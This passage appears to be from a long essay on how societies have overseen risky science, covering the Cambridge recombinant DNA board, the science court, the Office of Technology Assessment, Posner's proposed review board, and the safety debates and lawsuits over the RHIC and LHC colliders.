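Cambridge is good evidence against the usual objection that lay judges can't follow the science. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* records praise for the board from both Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, and George Wald, a biologist who opposed it. Meselson's one reservation was about the EK2 rule, which he thought would make even P4 experiments safe. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board, replied that NIH might later downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and that the rule added a precaution with little trouble for researchers. This was a sensible judgement about how much inconvenience a margin of safety is worth, and making it didn't require training in biology.

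The board still depended on experts for its technical options. It took most of its rules from NIH, and the EK2 idea came from a University of Michigan study. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had both the more polished argument and the existing data. A jury in those conditions could reach the right answer because of the polish rather than the data, and it could be misled if the better speakers had the worse evidence.

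Speed is a more serious problem. Two and a half years passed between the Berg letter and the Cambridge ordinance. The local delay had little effect on Harvard, whose laboratories would not be ready until May or June 1977, but MIT already had some P3 laboratories waiting. In a field that changes every few months, a panel like this could end up judging last year's experiments. The council also had no power outside the city. Barbara Ackerman, a councillor who supported the research, said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. People elsewhere, who might also have caught whatever escaped, had no vote in Cambridge.

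Public hearings can also spread hazardous detail. Cambridge could debate recombinant DNA in the open because people mainly feared an accident, and explaining how one could happen makes it less likely. If the fear is deliberate misuse, as it partly is in the later disputes over virus research and mirror life, a public hearing on how to make a germ more dangerous could do harm. A lay panel could hear such evidence in private, but then other residents would have to trust its conclusions, roughly as they had to trust the scientists'.

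Cambridge showed that local oversight need not drive research away. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says the rules helped to attract Biogen in 1983. He has an interest in thinking so, and having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more.

### Relaxing the rules

At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb it. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of turning K-12 into a dangerous germ. The strain could not colonise a normal human gut, and adding a bit of foreign DNA didn't make it infectious. Experiments also suggested that unaltered bacteria outcompeted altered ones, and that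 similar recombinations happened in nature.

That December an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting about loosening the guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber, *Recombinant DNA*, 1977). NIH made no substantial change until the end of 1978. The rules lagged the evidence by a year or more, even though the Asilomar statement had said from the start that the dangers might prove smaller than feared and that the standards should change as knowledge grew.

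No known public health crisis has followed from recombinant DNA. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the decisions of 1975 by that record or by the technique's enormous benefits. He is right if the question is whether people acted reasonably, since they could wait without giving up much while they looked for evidence, and they found some. The record is stronger evidence about the hazard itself than the world's survival after one bomb test, because within little more than a decade thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones. But most of that experience comes from experiments that the rules allowed, so it shows that ordinary work with weakened *E. coli* is safe and is much weaker evidence about the experiments with dangerous germs that scientists at Asilomar said to put off.

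## The science court, the Office of Technology Assessment and other plans for a standing body

The scientists at Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge each met to answer a single question. Since the 1960s, several Americans have argued instead for a standing body that would already have staff, rules and some reputation when the next alarm came. Congress created one for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and closed it in 1995, but most of the other plans were never carried out.

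### A court for facts only

Field, in *Science Courts*, traces the first of these plans to March 1967, when the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz described it to a House subcommittee. A scientist who advises on a missile or a pesticide usually also has an opinion about whether to build it or ban it, and officials can't easily tell where the science stops. Kantrowitz wanted an institution that would give them only the science. In 1976 a task force advising President Gerald Ford turned the idea into a procedure, published it in the journal *Science* and aired it at a public meeting in Leesburg, Virginia. The press called it the science court. It would have worked roughly like this:

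1. The organisers pick a dispute on which the government has to decide, and rewrite it as a set of factual questions.
2. They appoint an advocate for each side, called a case manager.
3. They choose the judges, who are established scientists from neighbouring fields, and a referee to run the hearing.
4. The advocates state their factual claims. Any claim that the other side doesn't challenge counts as agreed.
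5. The advocates cross-examine each other about the claims still in dispute.
6. The judges publish the agreed claims and their opinions on the disputed ones, and recommend no policy.

The judges come from neighbouring fields because specialists in the disputed field have probably taken a side, while outsiders might not follow the argument. In the Cambridge dispute, a science court could have considered whether the K-12 strain of *E. coli* can live in a normal human gut. The city council would still have decided whether Harvard should have its laboratory.

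Nobody ran a full test of the science court. Ford lost the election in November 1976, and the plan had stalled by 1978. Minnesota came fairly close when its governor offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line at all, as well as its health effects, and the court never sat. *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a 1993 journal issue on the idea, conceded that "the marketplace for social innovation" had largely rejected it.

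Some critics thought the plan naive, and others thought it authoritarian, presumably because a verdict from eminent judges might be treated as official truth. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff suggests more cynically that scientists may like "courts" because they get to settle their own disputes there, using the methods they know best.

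Mazur had independently thought of a scheme similar to the science court and served on Ford's task force, but he called himself an agnostic about the court's merits. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) looked at trial runs that universities had staged and concluded that his original aims probably didn't require judges. If he is right, most of the benefit comes from making each side write down its claims and answer an informed opponent, which any agency could arrange without founding a court.

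### Can facts and values be separated?

The main objection to the science court is that its first step, separating scientific issues from policy issues, can't be done cleanly. Vice President Al Gore's 1993 report on reforming the federal government dismissed the proposal, doubting that anyone could separate the two, partly because politics so often shapes how people define the problem. It recommended that agencies set up science advisory boards instead.

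Kantrowitz replied two years later in a short essay, *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995). He follows the philosophers David Hume and Karl Popper in holding that no statement of fact implies, on its own, what anyone should do. An official with all the facts still has to add a value to reach a decision, so facts and values are distinct. He claimed only that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", not that anyone could do it perfectly. He suspected that Gore didn't want to try, because an official who controls both can shade the facts to suit the policy. He also asked whose values the members of Gore's advisory boards would represent.

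This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the separation is impossible, but a weaker one to the complaint about defining the problem. The Cambridge city manager asked only about public health within the city, and a science court given the same question would have heard nothing about biological weapons, however fair its judges were.

Inductive risk is also a problem, because the judges' standard of proof would depend partly on how bad a mistake would be. The court could partly avoid this by publishing a range of probabilities and letting officials choose the threshold. Kantrowitz would probably have agreed, since he thought the most important facts to publish were admissions of what science doesn't yet know.

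He also proposed a simpler rule that needs no court. Any scientist who addresses the public or officials on a policy matter should be ready to answer questions in public, including from "expert adversaries". Under that rule, somebody would have asked Arthur Compton to show the calculation behind his three-in-a-million estimate.

In the essay, Kantrowitz accuses the climate scientist Stephen Schneider of mixing facts with values, and repeats Schneider's well-known remark about finding the right balance between being effective and being honest. He leaves out the next sentence, in which Schneider hoped that this meant being both, an omission that an opposing advocate would have pointed out.

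Kantrowitz also worried that fears accumulate because they are tested less than hopes. People act on their hopes and so tend to find out which are false, but they respond to fears with restrictions, which can prevent anyone from finding out whether the fears were justified. The recombinant DNA rules, which outlasted the evidence for them by a year or more, partly support his argument. But some fears of extinction can be tested only partially, for example by feeding weakened bacteria to volunteers or measuring nitrogen fusion in an accelerator, and a science court could at least have identified which of those tests had not been done.

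### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of Congress voted on supersonic airliners and missile defences with technical advice that came largely from the executive branch, which often wanted the projects funded. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress its own source of advice.

Twelve members of Congress formed the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment, six from each chamber and six from each party, so neither party could outvote the other. The office also had a council of outside advisers. The office's report to Congress on its work in 1975 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1976) lists among them an ecologist, the dean of a medical school and the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor.

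A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee, which the board had to approve. Staff then assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, such as companies, unions and campaigners. The panel criticised drafts but didn't have to agree with the final report, and the staff remained responsible for it. After outside review and the board's consent, the office published the report, which set out options for Congress without recommending one. A full study commonly took well over a year. Kantrowitz had wanted to exclude values from the process, but the office deliberately included people whose values conflicted.

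By the time it closed, the Office of Technology Assessment had about 200 staff and an annual budget of just over $20 million, and it had published about 750 reports and papers. Few of them dealt with anything that could threaten humanity as a whole. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, from 1979, was an exception.

The Office of Technology Assessment's most serious fight was over President Ronald Reagan's plan, announced in 1983, to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Garfield suggested in *Contemplating a Science Court* that the plan's technical feasibility would be a suitable question for Kantrowitz's court, but the office assessed it instead. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, which judged a near-perfect shield too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw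 the paper, but the office refused after having outside experts review the complaint. A longer study in 1988 warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real attack. The Pentagon kept the study's last three chapters classified.

Here the office worked as a standing body should. Congressional committees requested the work, and staff with no stake in the weapons carried it out. The staff could see secret material, but the Defense Department, whose program they were judging, had a say in how much of it the public saw. The office had no power to stop the program, and Congress, which did, kept funding the research. The office's technical judgement has held up well, as nobody has built the missile shield that Reagan described four decades ago.

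### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. They didn't repeal the 1972 Act that created the office, so Congress could in principle reopen it by funding it again.

Many admirers of the Office of Technology Assessment believe it was closed for political reasons. Some conservatives had distrusted the office since the 1970s, when Senator Edward Kennedy chaired its board and they regarded it as his private staff. Its reports on missile defence had embarrassed a Republican president. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members could talk to scientists themselves.

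The timing doesn't fit revenge very well, though. The worst of the missile defence dispute had happened seven to eleven years earlier, and a Republican Senate had kept funding the office during it. Prominent Republicans on the board, including Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save the office. Houghton persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the Senate refused.

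It seems more likely that the office had too few defenders. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs who had used it most lost their posts in January 1995. Most other members had never asked it for anything, its long reports often arrived late in the debate, and the public had barely heard of it. It was also small enough to abolish outright, which let the new majority say it had eliminated an agency. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had done work for far more members and survived, despite deep cuts in the same period. Politics still determined when the office closed, but an ordinary budget cut can be enough to end a neutral body that has few supporters, even if it has no powerful enemies.

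The auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, took over part of the work. It began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. It is more secure than the old office was, but it has a single head, the Comptroller General, instead of a board split equally between the parties.

### Posner's review board

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and law professor, wanted a body with much more power. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) concentrates on asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He opens the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* by insisting that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists". He had noticed that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island chose the four physicists who judged whether its new collider was safe. Stone (2005), in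 *Anti-Prognostication*, summarises Posner's complaint that these assessors stood to gain prestige and career benefits if the collider succeeded.

Posner suggested that Congress consider a law requiring a federal board to review all research projects in specified fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and to forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival" (quoted in Kapusta, *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, 2008). Supporters sometimes describe a board with less power. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020) endorses the idea and recommends that all the board's meetings be open, but describes it as an advisory body that would inform public debate.

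An advisory board would only assess risks, while Posner's board would also decide which ones are acceptable, because judging whether a risk is "undue" requires weighing it against the benefits. His board would therefore combine the two jobs that Kantrowitz spent decades trying to separate.

Kapusta, a physicist, defends the Brookhaven panel by arguing that its members had not worked closely together and that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations. Those are reasons to trust the panel to catch errors, but they don't address Posner's worry that all four members wanted the same experiment to go ahead. Kapusta concedes that having two opposing camps argue the case makes good sense to a lawyer or a layperson.

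Posner wanted to make these decisions by cost-benefit analysis, and he tried it on the collider. He valued a human life at $50,000, far below the usual few million, because he thought people barely care about very small risks. He doubled the world's population of 6 billion as a crude allowance for future generations, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the collider would destroy the Earth, which makes an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3 per cent a year, that comes to about $500 million. He put the collider's other costs at $1.7 billion and its benefits at $2.1 billion. The collider is therefore worth $400 million if the risk is ignored but loses $100 million if it is counted, so by his analysis it should close.

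*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review by an environmental policy scholar, shows that it takes little to change the answer. The table applies some of Parson's alternative figures one at a time and keeps Posner's other figures unchanged.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost of extinction | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| None (Posner's own figures) | $500 million | −$100 million |
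| Yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million | $10 million | +$390 million |
| A life is worth $2 million | about $20 billion | about −$20 billion |
| Benefits are $200 million a year, not $250 million | $500 million | −$500 million |

Parson thinks people would produce such calculations mostly to justify a decision they had already made. He credits the exercise with forcing them to ask what the research is worth and to accept that the public may control it. But he argues that giving up a field of science because of a tiny risk is a choice about what kind of society people want, and he doesn't believe that adding up what each person would pay can settle it.

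Another of Posner's methods compares what society spends on avoiding a disaster with the loss it would cause. The world spent about $4 million a year looking for dangerous asteroids. Posner put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion, so that budget would be about right if the yearly chance of impact were roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more. Parson agrees about asteroids but points out that the method ignores whether spending would help, which matters because money spent on trying to reduce a risk is wasted if no measure can reduce it.

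Parson also writes that official climate assessments stick to well-supported middle estimates and neglect unlikely extremes, even though the extremes may matter more for decisions. Researchers who discuss the extremes can harm their careers. A respected permanent board with real power would come under the same pressure, even though assessing unlikely extremes would be its whole job. Parson sees a further difficulty with bioterrorism, because the assessors would have to work partly in secret and still be trusted, and he knows of no obvious way to arrange that.

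### The state as the greater danger

Libertarians object to the board itself. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) argues that Posner answers every danger with more state power and ignores the worst danger, the state, which it says killed at least 170 million of its own people in the twentieth century. The collider belonged to the US Department of Energy, and no private investor had much reason to build one, so the review argues that ending government funding would remove the risk. It also argues that politics would surely corrupt a board of officials doing cost-benefit analysis.

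The record of governments is a serious reason to limit what they may do in the name of safety, and it counts heavily against some of Posner's other ideas, such as accepting comprehensive surveillance. It counts for less against a board that can only refuse permission for an experiment. The review also makes a large concession in a footnote, which says a billionaire should "probably not" be free to build such a collider with his own money, since he couldn't confine the harm to people who had consented. Somebody would then have to stop him. Cutting off public money also does nothing about a danger that private companies pay for, as they do with frontier AI.

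### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

Congress has never created Posner's board. A more modest plan, the Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), offered wording for a presidential order directing the White House office that reviews federal regulations to convene a working group and begin a government-wide assessment of catastrophic risks, including those from AI and bioengineering. The plan would have used an existing office and needed no new law.

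Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act requires an assessment every ten years. It also requires the federal emergency agency to plan how to keep people alive after a catastrophe and to rehearse the plan, so it focuses more on coping with disasters than on preventing them.

The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a research centre run by RAND to do the first assessment. RAND (2024) covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The government's list did not include colliders, which Posner had worried about twenty years earlier, when he set aside superintelligent machines as a distant prospect.

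RAND treated AI mainly as something that could worsen other hazards, such as nuclear war and pandemics, though it also considered that people might lose control over their own affairs. RAND's analysts had no product to defend, but the Act gave them no right to inspect AI companies, let alone stop them. As of 2026, it is hard to identify a federal decision that depended on the assessment. Its inconclusive finding on AI would also be difficult to prove wrong. The next assessment isn't due until about 2034, which may be soon enough for supervolcanoes but too late for AI.

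## Particle colliders: laboratories, critics and courts

The collider in Posner's cost-benefit calculations was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. A second dispute followed over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on in September 2008. Colliders turn the energy of fast-moving particles into new matter. Physicists build more powerful ones partly in the hope of making something nobody has predicted, and critics worried that something unpredicted might be dangerous.

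Most of the argument about RHIC concerned strangelets. The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. Kent lists what would have to be true for one to destroy the Earth in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*:

1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Some strangelets have a negative electric charge, so they attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive.
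3. The collider can make a negative strangelet.
4. The strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It absorbs nuclei and grows, staying negative, until it has consumed the planet.

Physicists generally accept the theoretical arguments against the existence of stable strange matter and negatively charged strangelets, and against their production at RHIC. Kent adds that if all of these arguments were wrong, a runaway reaction would be plausible.

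People mainly feared that the LHC would create microscopic black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity seems weak because it spreads into them. Gravity would then be much stronger at very short distances, and a collision might concentrate enough energy to make a black hole. If the black hole lasted, it could settle inside the Earth and swallow the planet.

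Physicists also considered vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a small bubble of it into a lower one. The bubble would grow at the speed of light, and life probably could not exist inside it.

### The safety committees

The RHIC dispute grew out of an exchange of letters in *Scientific American* in July 1999. Walter Wagner, a reader, feared that RHIC would make strangelets, and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied. Brookhaven's director then appointed a committee of four, including Wilczek. CERN later set up two committees for the LHC (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*).

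| | RHIC, 1999 | LHC, 2003 | LHC, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | John Marburger, director of Brookhaven | Luciano Maiani, director-general of CERN | CERN's management |
| Who sat on it | Robert Jaffe (leader), Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss, Frank Wilczek | Physicists, all but one from outside CERN | John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev, Urs Wiedemann |
| Its answer on black holes | RHIC is too weak to make them | The LHC might make them, but they would evaporate | Astronomical evidence shows that even lasting ones would do no harm |

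Physicists changed their answer on whether a collider could make black holes because the theory changed. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if extra dimensions exist. CERN's 2003 committee then relied on Hawking radiation, which should make a tiny black hole evaporate almost instantly. Most physicists trust the theory, but nobody has observed the radiation, and the LHC might have provided evidence of it only by making black holes. William Unruh, who had helped to develop the theory, later questioned it.

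CERN's second committee was much less independent than its first. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, counts all five members as CERN theorists, while Cartlidge counts one outsider. They probably differ over Tkachev, whose CERN affiliation appears in the first version of the committee's report but not in the second. One member, Mangano, had also co-written the main paper the committee relied on with Steven Giddings of the University of California, who was due to take up a visiting post at CERN. A physics journal published the paper after peer review, and CERN's scientific policy committee, whose members come from outside the laboratory, endorsed the conclusions.

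### The cosmic-ray argument

All these committees could read everything that physicists had published, but nobody had run these collisions in a laboratory before. They therefore looked for places where nature had already done the experiment. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this approach against vacuum decay in 1983. It works like this:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with far more energy than any collider can supply.
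2. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets, cosmic rays would have made it many times already.
3. It would have destroyed the Moon or visibly damaged many stars.
4. The Moon has lasted 4.5 billion years, and the stars look normal.
5. A collider that runs for a few years is therefore very unlikely to make such a thing.

Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever comes out keeps moving forward very fast. A fast strangelet might break up before it could start a reaction, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions can nearly cancel, so a dangerous object might stay where it was made. The Moon's survival is much weaker evidence that such an object would be harmless.

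In 1999, Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN argued that the observed number of supernovae limits how often dangerous strangelets can form. Cosmic rays sometimes hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars in explosions that astronomers would count as supernovae.

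Giddings and Mangano argued first that several theories all predict that black holes would evaporate rapidly. If those theories are wrong, the Earth's survival would still show that electrically charged black holes are harmless, because cosmic rays would usually make charged ones and ordinary matter could stop them. This argument fails if the black holes can shed their charge, but a black hole that can't evaporate probably can't shed its charge either.

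In case that also failed, they considered black holes that were both stable and electrically neutral. In some versions of the theory, such a hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth's remaining lifetime. In the others, cosmic rays would also have made black holes inside white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to trap even fast-moving holes. Those holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, yet astronomers can see old white dwarfs. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that this still didn't exclude a disaster, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points before the LHC started.

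The problem of speed doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread from wherever the collision happened. But nobody could survive a bubble reaching them, so people would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, and corrected for it using estimates of when planets formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

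### A bound of 120 deaths

Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years, and described this as a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, and the true risk from RHIC could be zero. Kent asks whether the bound alone should reassure anybody, and suggests imagining that the true risk is as high as the bound allows. On the usual assumption that people dislike large losses at least in proportion to their size, running that risk would be as bad as certainly killing 120 people. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC on those terms. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.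 He was wrong, because multiplying the chance of a loss by its size is a basic step in comparing risks.

Dar's team also wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their upper limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, and over 500 million years that adds up to 1. The result was therefore compatible with RHIC almost certainly destroying the Earth during that time.

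Jaffe's committee made a similar mistake with the Moon. It calculated three limits, using assumptions of varying pessimism about how strangelets form and survive.

| Assumptions | Limit in the first version | Limit in the revised version | Expected deaths at the revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Less favourable | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
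| Most pessimistic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version, the four physicists wrote that even the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying humanity would mean 600,000 expected deaths. For comparison, Johnson notes that particle physicists don't announce a new particle until the chance of seeing such data by accident is below about 1 in 3.5 million.

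It is hard to believe that four physicists found a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable, and Kent offers a better explanation. On their most pessimistic assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, or practically zero, so the fact that it is still there seems very reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1-in-10,000 chance.

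After Kent's criticism, Jaffe's committee revised its paper. It removed the comment about a comfortable margin and stated that it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability against the consequences. It also stressed that the theoretical arguments against strangelets were sufficient on their own. Kent doesn't dispute this, and it may well be right. But Brookhaven had publicised the original case and, as Kent understands it, the government had approved RHIC partly on that basis. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the uncorrected version.

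Kent bases his own, very strict standard on British radiation rules, which treated a yearly chance above one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Scaled up to the world's population, the limit is about one in a thousand trillion a year, before counting future generations. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser "asteroid test", which would accept any risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He concedes that his comparison with radiation rules leaves out the benefits of research. His standard also demands more precision than any single calculation can probably provide, because calculations contain mistakes.

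### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that last problem into a formula. A safety argument is either sound or flawed, so a disaster can happen in two ways that don't overlap: with a sound argument or with a flawed one. The chance of each is the chance of being in that situation times the chance of disaster once there. Adding them gives:

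P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand.

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ one in a billion
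- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. With 6.5 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from about 6 to about 6,500. Making the report's figure smaller would hardly lower the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were checked as closely as those in leading journals. The supernova argument about strangelets took around 30 steps, so if each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. For years, even Kent's critique gave the most pessimistic limit from Jaffe's committee as twice its real value.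 Kent published a correction in 2015 after Johnson asked about it.

P(disaster if it is flawed) is much harder to estimate, and Ord and his co-authors admit that nobody really knows what value to give it. Even if the supernova count were wrong, a disaster would still require that negative strangelets be possible and that RHIC make one. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion.

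A related objection is that the formula could be used to block anything, since any proof of safety might be wrong. Even dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some way nobody has thought of. Ord and his co-authors reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how one would end the world, but people can describe how a collider would. Somebody then has to judge how plausible that description is, and the physicists and their critics already disagreed about that.

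The formula is more useful as a reason to ask for a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Giddings and Mangano's three stages helped for this reason, although the same two people wrote all three and might have repeated a mistake. Ord and his colleagues recommend having other people redo the calculations and setting up a "red team" to try to show that the danger is real. Neither laboratory seems to have appointed one, which left the job to volunteers like Kent and Plaga.

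### What the courts did

In May 1999, before Jaffe's committee reported, Wagner had sued in California to stop RHIC. The court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. He sued again in New York in 2000, and that court dismissed the case because he was still pursuing the California lawsuit.

He and another plaintiff then sued in Hawaii over the LHC. They relied on an American environmental law, but the judge ruled that American money and participation in a European project were not enough to give the court jurisdiction under that law. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland make it immune from legal proceedings in both countries. Opponents also brought cases in Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights. By February 2010, according to Cartlidge, no court had ruled on whether the colliders were safe.

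Wagner's suit against RHIC might have failed even in the right state. People can sue the American government only if it has agreed to be sued. Johnson explains that the main law allowing negligence claims excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion. The law also offers only money after the damage, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed.

Judges can stop dangerous activities in other settings. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites a 1946 case in which an American appeals court sided with a railway when coal mining threatened to make the ground sink under its tracks. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that would forbid almost everything. In 1997 opponents of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked a federal court in Hawaii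 to stop its launch. This court was more willing to consider the odds, and used estimates of probabilities and costs in refusing.

### Judging the assessors

Johnson accepts that judges can't check the physics of black holes. He thinks they can judge whether the people who did check it are reliable, much as they already judge expert witnesses. He proposes that courts look at:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly
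- whether the work is complicated enough to hide errors, and whether similar work has gone wrong before
- whether the scientists' culture makes them slow to notice danger
- whether the assessors have a stake in the answer
- whether anyone may have lied or faked results

He also suggests a shortcut, comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the LHC's black holes safe to ignore, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough damage.

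On most of these points, CERN does badly. Its safety case changed twice in ten years. The LHC's builders had also missed simple mistakes. In 2007 one of its magnets, made by the American laboratory Fermilab, exploded during a test because of a design error that four reviews had missed. In 2008 a faulty connection damaged 53 magnet units. These failures show that several rounds of expert review can miss something basic, as Castle Bravo's designers had, though they don't show that the physicists were wrong about black holes.

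The culture looks even worse. About half of the world's particle physicists use CERN, so few experts could have been entirely disinterested. In an earlier paper, Johnson had raised the possibility of groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree overrides its members' critical thinking. CERN's chief scientific officer said in 2007 that the laboratory told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. After Rees said that the risk was no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and got a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. Johnson found no sign of dishonesty in the safety work itself.

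But Johnson is too harsh about the changing theory. He writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, whereas Ord and colleagues describe evaporation by Hawking radiation as the first of Giddings and Mangano's three stages. Giddings and Mangano kept the old argument and added two more in case it failed, as a careful assessor should.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any experiment at the frontier of science would do badly on this test, because the theory is new, the calculations are complicated, and the people who understand them usually want the experiment to happen. Johnson wants laboratories to be able to win some cases, but it's hard to see how a large laboratory could. His test also measures how far to trust a safety assessment, not how dangerous the collider is, so a judge who finds the assessors unreliable still doesn't know whether to stop it. It would make more sense for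 the judge to order a new review by people with no stake in the answer, and to consider a halt only if CERN refused or the reviewers found a problem.

### Why most physicists weren't worried

Ellis complained that Johnson had written like a prosecutor in a television drama. He told Cartlidge that new speculations about danger always come back to the cosmic-ray argument, and that there was "no scientific motivation" for the reviews, which were a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the answer was obvious, but critics understandably took the remark as a confession of bias. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone is sure of an answer because the evidence is overwhelming or because they never seriously considered another.

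The physicists had strong reasons for their confidence. Collisions with more energy than the LHC's happen billions of times a second across the universe. Giddings and Mangano had dealt with the problem of speed. Strangelets would need several unlikely things to be true at once, and the 2008 committee concluded that the LHC was even less likely to make them than RHIC was.

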